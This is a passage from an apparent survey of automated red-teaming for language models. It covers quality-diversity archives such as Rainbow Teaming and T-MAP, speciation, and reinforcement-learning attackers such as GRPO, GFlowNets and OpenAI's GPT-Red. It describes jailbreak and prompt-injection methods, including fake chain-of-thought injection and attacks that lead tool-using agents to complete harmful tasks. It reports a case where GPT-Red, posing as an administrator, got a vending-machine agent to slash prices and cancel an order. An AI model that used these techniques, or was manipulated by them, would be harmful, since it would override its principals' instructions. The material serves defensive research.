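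MAP-Elites changes a solution and then measures which cell the result belongs in. For prompts, that would take a classifier, which might put them in the wrong cell. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the destination cell before changing the prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak, and draws a parent prompt from anywhere in the archive. An attacker model rewrites the parent twice, once for the new risk category and once for the new style. If the result shares too much wording with its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the cell then holds whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer.

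To see how the archive changes, suppose the one for the bookshop's assistant is a small grid. Its rows are two secrets, the culprit and the motive, and its columns are two styles, role play and a school essay. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, this example gives each prompt a score instead of comparing prompts in pairs.

| Cell | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
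| Culprit, role play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Culprit, essay | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.7 |
| Motive, role play | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Motive, essay | empty | **0.1** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In update 1, the attacker model rewrites the culprit role play as an essay request about the motive. The new prompt scores only 0.1, but the program stores it because its cell is empty. In update 2, the attacker model rewrites this weak prompt as an essay request about the culprit. The questions about the suspects' reasons work well there, and the new version scores 0.7 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.3. In update 3, the attacker model rewrites the culprit role play as another essay request about the culprit. This prompt scores 0.65, higher than three of the four stored prompts, but the program discards it because the prompt already in its cell scores 0.7.

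A search that kept only the four highest-scoring of these six prompts would keep those that scored 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.3. Three of the four are essays, and all four are about the culprit, so no prompts about the motive would remain.

In the 2024 experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge what share of stored prompts drew an unsafe reply. After 2,000 rounds, this was about 92% for Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The archive did worse when each cell could draw only on its own prompt. It also did worse when the program wrote new prompts from scratch instead of reusing stored ones, which they measured in a separate experiment on trivia questions that Llama 2 7B Chat gets wrong. Reusing stored questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% without reuse.

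The Rainbow Teaming paper also compares its method with PAIR on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, using the same attacker model for both. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted at least one success on 41 requests for Rainbow Teaming and on 11 for PAIR, even though PAIR generated twice as many prompts. The benchmark's own classifier counted 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but the number of successes depended heavily on which classifier was used.

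An archive also shows only which attacks work on the model it was built against. Of the prompts found on Mistral 7B, 96% worked on that model and 1% worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, while 64% of the prompts found on Llama 2 worked on Mistral. A grid filled by attacking a weak model may therefore be a poor guide to which attacks work on a stronger one.

The wording filter does much to keep the prompts varied. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' average overlap with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the attacker model copied effective prompts into many cells. It could do this because the categories overlap and no step checks that a rewritten prompt uses the style of its cell. A full grid can therefore still contain many similar prompts, which the grid was meant to prevent.

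### Several prompts in each cell

An archive that keeps only one prompt per cell discards good prompts whenever a better one fills the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. Its judge estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, and the archive keeps every prompt whose reply scores above 0.6. The program writes 20 candidates per round, and it can score a whole batch at once because it no longer has to compare candidates with each stored prompt in turn.

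After 1,000 rounds, the archives held about 6,400 to 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. When the starting prompts came from one public dataset, 83% of the stored prompts worked on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 6% for Rainbow Teaming. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 71% and 36%.

These gaps look larger than they should, partly because RainbowPlus includes in its archive only prompts that its judge rates as likely successes, whereas Rainbow Teaming keeps the best prompt for a cell even if it fails. RainbowPlus may also have had many more attempts, if the Rainbow Teaming runs generated one candidate per round as in the original design.

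Generating a hundred times as many prompts also doesn't produce a hundred times the variety. Dang and colleagues measured variety as one minus the average word overlap between prompts, and both methods scored about 0.84. For RainbowPlus they measured only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing thousands of prompts took too much computation. It is still unclear whether the rest are distinct attacks or slight rewordings.

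Dang and colleagues measured the percentage of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests on which each method succeeded. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% over 12 models, most of them small open models from 2023, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds up a library of strategies, averaged 77.2%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two commercial models tested, RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 3.3% for the plain requests. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus did poorly here because it has no warm-up phase in which to learn what works.

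### Evolving strategies instead of text

An archive can store things other than prompts. EvoFlint stores plans for whole conversations, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) goes beyond collecting prompts by training the attackers themselves to be varied. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short descriptions of attacks, each with a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding and a persona. A template turns each description into a prompt. Mutations change parts of the description, such as the encoding, so they always change how the attack works, not just its phrasing.

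The grid crosses six strategies with six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, giving 216 cells. In January 2026, Mitra ran 30 generations of 30 attacks against three commercial models. A program scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases, giving 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and up to 1 for compliance. The best attacks on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.8 and combined an encoding with a hypothetical scenario or an imitation of a longer conversation. Attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash also reached 0.8, but one of its weak points was an encoded direct request. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4. A fourth model, the small coding model Devstral, complied with everything.

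A developer can read these results more easily than a list of prompts, since each cell is a combination to defend against. But the results are rough. All the attacks used the same vague placeholder request, so compliance shows little about whether a model would help with a specific harm. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the scoring was wrong about 12% of the time. Nearly every attack against Claude got the same score, so the scores couldn't guide the search toward stronger attacks, and the result is weak evidence of robustness.

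This problem also probably doesn't need an evolutionary search. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can move directly from cell to cell, because it could then try every cell. Six main strategies, seven options for a second strategy (including none) and six encodings make 252 combinations, before counting personas. Mitra's budget of 900 attacks was enough to try each combination more than three times. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, and an exhaustive run would have shown which of the other 180 the templates cannot reach.

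### Species without a grid

A search can group attacks without defining a grid in advance. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) extend ToxSearch, their search for prompts that draw toxic replies, so that it groups prompts by similarity as it finds them. In the extended version, ToxSearch-S, each group is a species and its highest-scoring member is the leader.

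The distance between two prompts is

*d* = 0.7 × (1 − *c*) / 2 + 0.3 × *r*.

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The term *r* compares the replies on eight scores, such as toxicity, and scales the difference to between 0 and 1. A new prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if *d* is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, from which it can later start a new species.

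If two prompts have *c* = 0.6 and their replies get identical scores, *d* is 0.14, so they can share a species. If the scores differ by *r* = 0.4, *d* is 0.26 and they can't. Prompts that read alike can therefore end up in different species because of their replies. But matching replies aren't enough to group prompts that read very differently. With *c* = 0.2, for example, the text alone contributes 0.28 to *d*, so the prompts stay apart even if their replies score the same.

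Each species keeps its 25 best members, and two species merge when their leaders come within 0.25 of each other. If a species supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program stops breeding from it, which frees the budget for the other species.

In five runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. With species, the median toxicity of the ten most toxic prompts rose from 0.45 to 0.66, and the prompts covered more topics. But the highest scores are the best of five runs, so one lucky run could have produced much of the gap between them.

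A larger test in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) did not reproduce that result. Shelar and Desell gave ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus about 1,000 scored replies each, again on Llama 3.1 8B, and ran each method seven times. ToxSearch-S now had the lowest median peak score, although the differences were not statistically significant, and its best score rose more slowly than those of the other two. RainbowPlus's 50 most toxic prompts were the farthest apart, but those of ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters than RainbowPlus's, so a ranking by variety would depend on the measure used.

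How a program measures the similarity of two prompts matters as much as whether it forms species. In November 2026, Shelar and Desell compared two measures in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. One is the distance between embeddings, and the other is entailment, which uses a language model to judge whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. Grouping by leader works as in ToxSearch-S. Grouping by density links any prompts that have enough close neighbours, so a chain of small steps can join prompts that have little in common. In the bookshop, a question about the plot resembles one about the author, which resembles one about the author's next signing, so all three could end up in one species.

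The researchers first grouped 3,139 existing prompts into species and counted the prompts that didn't fit their species' topic. They then ran each combination ten times on Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run. A moderation model rated how much each reply assisted with something illicit, and the score was the average rating for the 50 best prompts.

| Similarity | Grouping | Off-topic members | Median number of species | Median score |
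|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | By leader | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | By density | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | By leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | By density | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | – | 0.60 |

Density grouping scored higher than leader grouping, but the confidence intervals for the difference include zero under both measures. The populations differed much more clearly in structure than in score. With entailment and density, nearly all the grouped prompts belonged to one species, yet this version tied for the highest score. Most of its top-scoring prompts were outside any species, and about half of those traced back to a single starting question. With embeddings and density, the 21 top-scoring species covered 20 different topics.

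A population can score highly even after its prompts have become very similar, and having many species doesn't guarantee variety among the best attacks. In every version, the 50 best prompts grew more alike as the search went on. Forming species changed which prompts survived but didn't prevent this convergence.

### Archives for agents that use tools

*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the archive to agents, which can send messages, run code or delete files as well as write harmful text. A prompt that gets past an agent's refusals may still fail to complete the harmful task because a tool call fails. The user's prompt asks the agent for the task, and the program judges everything the agent then does.

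The grid crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles. Each cell stores a prompt and the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. A judge assigns the record one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls ended in errors, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it. A new prompt replaces the stored one if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two records and prefers the one that came closer to causing the harm.

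Two additions use these records to write better prompts. When the attacker model adapts a successful prompt to another cell, an analyst model first explains why that prompt worked and why the destination cell's current prompt failed. The program also keeps a graph of tool calls, which records how often each tool succeeded or failed when the agent used it right after another tool. If sending a message usually works after reading a contact list but usually fails as the first call, the attacker model can write a prompt that leads the agent to read the list first.

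The main experiments used GPT-5 mini as the target in five settings, including email, Slack and a web browser, with 300 prompts per setting. On average, 57.8% of *T-MAP*'s stored prompts led the agent to complete the harmful task, compared with 32.5% for a version modelled on Rainbow Teaming. The whole sequence matters because a prompt can get past refusal without leading the agent to complete the task. In the browser, the Rainbow-style search got past refusal with more than half of its prompts, but only 3% of them succeeded, compared with 37.5% for *T-MAP*.

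Without the graph, complete successes fell from 58% to 46% and errors rose from 11% to 20%. Without the analyst, refusals rose from 12% to 16%. *T-MAP* reports that, among newer targets, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused comparatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 were easier to attack.

*T-MAP* also counts the distinct sequences of tool calls that achieved a harm, because a search could fill the grid by repeating one sequence in eight styles. *T-MAP*'s search found 21.8 sequences per setting, compared with 12.8 for the Rainbow-style search. That is 1.7 times as many, but its success rate was 1.8 times as high, so the extra variety may come from succeeding more often. More convincing evidence comes from a test with agents connected to several services, where 46% of the distinct sequences *T-MAP* found crossed from one service to another, compared with 16% for the Rainbow-style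 search. A larger number of successes can't by itself explain this difference, because these figures are shares.

### New attack classes or new wording

For every grid described here, people chose the categories before the search began. Shelar and Desell object that such a grid may miss attacks that fit none of its cells. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation, as do Dang and colleagues. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses an archive to attack models that grade reasoning, warns that a five-by-five grid doesn't cover the space of possible texts.

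The objection applies more to what a grid records than to what a search can find. An attacker model attempting role play may accidentally produce a trick nobody has named. If the trick works, the program stores it in the role-play cell, where only someone who reads the prompts themselves might notice it. In Rainbow Teaming, the next strong role-play prompt may overwrite it. RainbowPlus keeps such accidental finds but leaves thousands of prompts to sort through. Mitra's method can't produce them because it can only combine strategies from its list.

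A method without a grid needs no list of categories, but its distance measure then determines which attacks count as different, and embeddings mostly reflect subject matter and wording. Two role plays about different crimes may therefore be farther apart than a role play and a fake order about the same crime. The speciation results are consistent with this concern, since the best version maintained 20 *topics*, which helps show what a model will assist with but reveals little about how many ways there are past its refusals. ToxSearch-S partly addresses the problem by including the replies in its distance measure. However, their toxicity scores describe the harm in a reply, and two quite different tricks can produce the same harm. Mitra's method is the best at distinguishing mechanisms, because two cells with different strategies differ in mechanism by construction.

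Prompts from different cells may be more alike than their labels suggest. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that an archive's elites tend to occupy a small part of the search space because good solutions have features in common. Rainbow Teaming showed this pattern without its wording filter, and *OpenRT* (2026) measured almost no variety in its prompts across different requests. This can help a developer, since one fix might block the attacks in many cells, but only if the developer recognises that the cells share a weakness.

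Some newer measures of variety try to capture more directly how attacks work. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) takes the embedding of each successful prompt and subtracts that of the most similar failed one. The result should represent the change that made the attack work, and the method measures variety by how much these changes differ. The subtraction removes the topic the two prompts share, but the result can still reflect a difference in wording.

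*ASPIRE* (2026), which searches for prompt injections, labels each confirmed attack by its consequence, its method and where the injection was hidden, instead of using text distance. One of its scores is the probability that two attacks drawn at random have different labels. If nine attacks in ten use one method and the tenth uses another, the score is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If the two methods are equally common, it is 0.5. Rewording an attack can't raise the score, but a new method that has no label can't raise it either. *T-MAP*'s tool sequences need no labels because the program extracts them from the agent's actions. However, they capture variety in what an attack achieves, and a single trick for getting past refusals could lead to many sequences.

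Another way to test an archive is to train the model to refuse its prompts and then search again. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 archives. The success rate of 300 prompts from three other archives, built with the same grid, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming afresh against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The grid had the same hundred cells, so a category in which known attacks now fail can still contain others that work. The success rate doesn't show whether those attacks used new mechanisms or old ones in wording that the training had missed.

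## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

After the judge scores the replies, reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training may take tens of thousands of attacks, but afterwards the model can write a good attack on a new goal at the first attempt. GCG, by contrast, starts a new suffix for each request, and PAIR starts a new series of revisions, so neither improves at attacking from one request to the next.

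In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, to write single-message attacks on GPT-4.1. Its success rate on goals held out of training rose from 23% to 79%. A version of Qwen2.5 14B with its refusals removed but no attack training succeeded on only 22.5%, which shows that removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it a skilled attacker. The trained attacker also succeeded on 69% to 78% of the goals against three small open models that weren't used in its training, so some of what it learned must apply beyond GPT-4.1.

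### Early attackers and rewards for novelty

Reinforcement learning can make an attacker model succeed far more often, but its main weakness is that the attacker may mostly repeat one kind of attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind researchers used the model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot that was also based on Gopher. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Afterward, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew an offensive reply.

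This happened even though the training objective penalized KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. The 40% success rate came with the weakest penalty. With the strongest, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. The penalty therefore preserves variety but lowers the success rate somewhat. It only keeps the attacker close to its starting behavior and does not reward it for finding new kinds of attack.

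Rewarding novelty gives the attacker a reason to vary its prompts. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes an attacker that earned extra reward when the prompts in a batch differed from one another. Without that reward, it produced a very narrow set of prompts, some of which only repeated the same two or three words. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the idea of curiosity from research on exploration, where a program earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The attacker earns more for a prompt that differs from its earlier ones. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), the extra reward depends on differences in both meaning and short runs of words.

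The reports disagree on whether rewarding novelty makes attacks less successful. Hong and colleagues found that it widened coverage with equal or better effectiveness, whereas *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* says that such methods increased variety but reduced success. An attacker can also earn the novelty bonus with a new subject or phrasing instead of a new way to get past refusals.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* splits the problem into two steps. First, a language model generates many different goals and rules for judging success on each, so the attacker doesn't have to come up with varied goals itself. The attacker then makes a series of attempts and earns reward for succeeding in ways that differ from its past attempts. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods.

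### How group-relative training multiplies an attack

Many recent attackers learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and the program compares each attack's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is the attack's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*).

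A positive advantage makes the attack's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one goal and 2 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125. Before scaling, each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each failure has 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.33, gives scaled advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38. If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

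Comparing attacks with one another can make one family of attacks more common. Suppose the goal is to get the bookshop's assistant to reveal the novel's ending. Of the 16 attacks, four are role plays, two of which succeed, and the other 12 attacks fail. Suppose also that each update adds four role plays to the next group and that half of the role plays still succeed.

| Round | Role plays | Successes | Mean reward | Average advantage of role plays | Average advantage of other attacks |
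|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 16 | 2 | 0.125 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 8 of 16 | 4 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 12 of 16 | 6 | 0.375 | +0.125 | −0.375 |

These advantages are unscaled, so a family's average advantage is its success rate minus the group's. Role plays therefore keep gaining as long as they succeed more often than the group average. As they fill the group, they gain less from each update, and the other families' average advantages fall.

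Attacks that score below the group's mean can still be useful. If role plays succeed half the time, essay requests succeed 40% of the time and each makes up half the group, the mean reward is 0.45. Relative to that mean, role plays average +0.05 and essay requests −0.05. Training then makes essay requests rarer, even though they would show the developer a separate weakness. An archive would have kept both kinds of attack in different cells.

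Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attackers settle on a narrow set of framings. They tried two published remedies, both of which keep the attacker's choice of tokens random. One increased variety slightly but was difficult to tune. The other left the dominant strategy unchanged, which is possible because a model can word the same story in many different ways even when its choice of tokens is random.

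The narrowing may also limit what a defender learns. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to resist the 14B attacker while continuing to train the attacker. The success rate of attacks from the HarmBench benchmark then fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The success rate of Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, which differ from what this attacker writes, fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

### Measuring and tracing the loss of variety

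In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft published two studies of this narrowing. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender in three separate runs of 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker twice wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, updating its weights each time, and then the defender made one update on the attacks that had succeeded. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks.

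To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals after every update. Attack diversity retention is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, divided by the average distance before training. In one run the distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of about 60%.

At the final check, the three runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their variety. The share of goals on which the first attack broke the untrained defender had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Two of the runs became more varied during the first updates before they narrowed.

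The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. At the last update, however, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in another.

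Some of the measured loss occurs because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings whatever they contain. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, with retention of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after seeing low readings, which makes the final values look somewhat more certain than they are.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause. Tava made three new runs with the same models. The defender kept learning in one, stayed fixed in another, and kept learning in the third with the attacker's learning rate halved. Tava also reanalysed the 72 attacker updates from the earlier runs and considered six possible causes.

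| Possible cause | What Tava found |
|---|---|
| The defender blocks more attacks, so fewer kinds still work | The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender stayed fixed |
| Some attacks work better whether or not anyone trains on them | In every run, attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often |
| The reward multiplies whatever succeeds | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in each of the 72 earlier updates, including the first |
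| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may distort the mix | The selected attacks closely matched the full set |
| A few very large updates trap the attacker | The run with the halved learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its variety |
| The measure reacts to length instead of variety | Adjusting for length raised retention by 0.05 to 0.14 but left it below 1 |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not stop it. After 12 updates, the attacker retained 0.89 of its variety against the learning defender and 0.50 against the fixed one. After 24 updates, it retained 0.55 and 0.52, respectively. Retention first fell below 0.75 at update 16 with the learning defender and at update 10 with the fixed one.

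The length of that delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. The learning-defender and fixed-defender runs were set up identically until the first defender update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. Each defender update was only about 12 optimisation steps, so a defender that learns faster might have a larger effect.

Tava's most likely explanation combines two of the causes. Some attacks have an advantage from the start, and a reward for success alone then makes them more common. The late stages of the run with the learning defender fit this account well, with 83% to 88% of attacks beginning with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, slightly more often than attacks with other openings, which succeeded 52% of the time.

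Other evidence fits less well. In the three earlier runs, a family that was over-represented among the successes was hardly more likely than others to grow in the next round. In one of them, the mix of families became more even while the attacks within each family grew more alike. Narrowing can therefore happen within a family as well as by one family displacing the rest. None of the runs changed the reward, which would directly test whether the reward is responsible.

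### Rewarding attacks of a requested kind

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* does change the reward. Its method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. In each training step, the program picks a cell and tells the attacker which category and style to use. The reward is the expected product of three numbers:

P(requested category) × P(requested style) × P(unsafe reply).

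Judge models supply all three. Suppose the program specifies a role play, and the attacker writes a fake order from an authority instead. The reply is very probably unsafe (0.9) and in the right category (0.8), but the prompt is probably not a role play (0.1), so the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. For a real role play (0.9) in the same category (0.8) with a less clearly unsafe reply (0.6), the reward is 0.432. The attacker therefore gets a low reward if it repeats one successful trick when the program specifies a different one.

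As further safeguards, QDRT trains four attackers and stores past attacks in a MAP-Elites archive. Each attacker is responsible for some of the styles, and every 400 steps QDRT reassigns each style, favouring attackers that already produce it often. The archive can hold several prompts per cell, and the attackers keep learning from it. In tests on smaller targets, the instructions and the archive each improved the results.

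The main tests used three open models from 2024. On Llama 3.1 8B, QDRT's prompts filled 96% of the cells. An attacker trained by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, filled 58%, and Rainbow Teaming filled 40%. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, QDRT filled 98%.

Filled cells can still hold weak prompts. Dividing QDRT's total score on Llama 3.1 8B by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7, almost the same as for REINFORCE. QDRT therefore finds a wider range of attacks on this model, but they are of similar strength.

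The comparison also favours QDRT because its attackers were trained to fill the same grid that defines the score. QDRT still ranked first when a different model relabelled the styles afterwards, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge's labels. The lead may still depend on the categories, which people chose in advance, as they did for Rainbow Teaming.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

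A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the aim of training instead of the grid. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to make the average reward as high as possible. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best policy, in the absence of any penalty, is to use the first one every time. A GFlowNet learns to produce each attack *x* with probability

*P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / (sum of the rewards of all attacks).

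Here the rewards add up to 1.8, so the GFlowNet should produce the three attacks 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. It keeps producing the weaker attacks because their rewards are above zero.

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B to attack Gemma 3 4B, both small open models from 2025. They first fine-tuned the attacker on example attacks, then used GFlowNet training, and finally fine-tuned it on its own most successful attacks. The last two steps raised the share of successful prompts from 8% to 79% without the usual loss of variety, as the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

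That experiment did not include ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT) does. With the same number of training steps, a plain GFlowNet attacker filled 74% to 80% of the cells on the three target models, while REINFORCE filled 58% to 68%. QDRT also trains its attackers with GFlowNets but filled 96% or more, so the further improvement comes from what it adds to them.

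Sampling in proportion to reward balances individual texts rather than attack classes. If one trick has a thousand effective wordings and another has ten, all with equal rewards, the first trick will account for about 99% of the attacks. The similarity score doesn't show whether the attacks use different tricks, either. The sample prompts that Ozcam and colleagues print are mostly plain requests on different subjects, so the variety in their results may be largely in what the prompts ask for.

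### GPT-Red and self-play

The largest published training run for an attacker is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. Most of the training concerned prompt injection. (DialTree, which trains on whole conversations, belongs to the next section.)

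GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and its defenders train against each other. One round works as follows.

1. The program picks a defender, an ordinary task for it, a harmful goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. The program checks that the attack obeys the restrictions. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
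4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its task. Both then update their weights.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. Early in training, the attacker made simple attempts to override the developer's instructions, and more complex attacks appeared later. One of these, the fake chain of thought, imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own earlier thoughts. Nobody had supplied GPT-Red with this class of attack. Wallace and colleagues describe it as new when GPT-Red found it, though other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

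Self-play alone didn't prevent diversity collapse. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which agrees with Tava's finding that a learning defender isn't enough. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would beat them all. They trained one early attacker against nine fixed defenders, and its attacks on one defender often failed against the others. This shows that the attacker adapted to each defender, but not how many kinds of attack it could use against any one of them. Wallace and colleagues judge that variety by reading the attacks, and they report no measure like Tava's.

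### Trying attacks before submitting one

In step 2, the attacker uses a tool that runs a draft against the defender. The tool can return the defender's actions and token probabilities, as well as comments from judges. The attacker also has a terminal, so it can edit a draft or write code that generates several. In one case, the attacker found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

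Wallace and colleagues tested how much this tool helped an attacker with no special training. They let it query the defender the same number of times, either in independent attempts or in a sequence where it could see each result before writing the next attack. Success rose with more queries in both cases, but it was higher with the sequence, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

Training added to the gain from the tool. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without the tool. With the tool it did much better. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of calls, and it also tended to make more calls. Training therefore made the attacker better at searching for each goal rather than replacing the search. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still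 find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red also worked outside the simulations. It attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated copy. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

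### The effect on the hardened models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition.

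These figures are weaker evidence about attackers other than GPT-Red. The competition attacks are a fixed set that people wrote against earlier models. A low success rate for GPT-Red could mean that GPT-5.6 has few weaknesses left, or that it has learned to resist this particular attacker. GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, which used especially strong attacks and kinds of task left out of the training. It resisted between just over half and 89% of those attacks, depending on the test.

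GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Clearer evidence comes from a smaller controlled experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model with the query tool, and a model that learned by self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and were the most robust in the end, as measured on tests not used in training.

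GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks hidden in images, so its results provide little evidence about those. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has kept the model in-house, so outside researchers can't fill these gaps by testing it.

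## Searching over whole conversations

A conversation attack is a sequence of messages in which the attacker chooses each message in light of the replies so far. If *q* stands for a message and *r* for a reply, the history after *t* turns is

*h*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, *q*₂, *r*₂, …, *q*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

The attacker chooses the next message using its goal and *h*ₜ. The target answers using *h*ₜ and the new message, but it doesn't receive the goal. The attack succeeds if the judge marks any reply as a success. PAIR and TAP also use the target's replies to revise their prompts, but the target never receives their earlier attempts.

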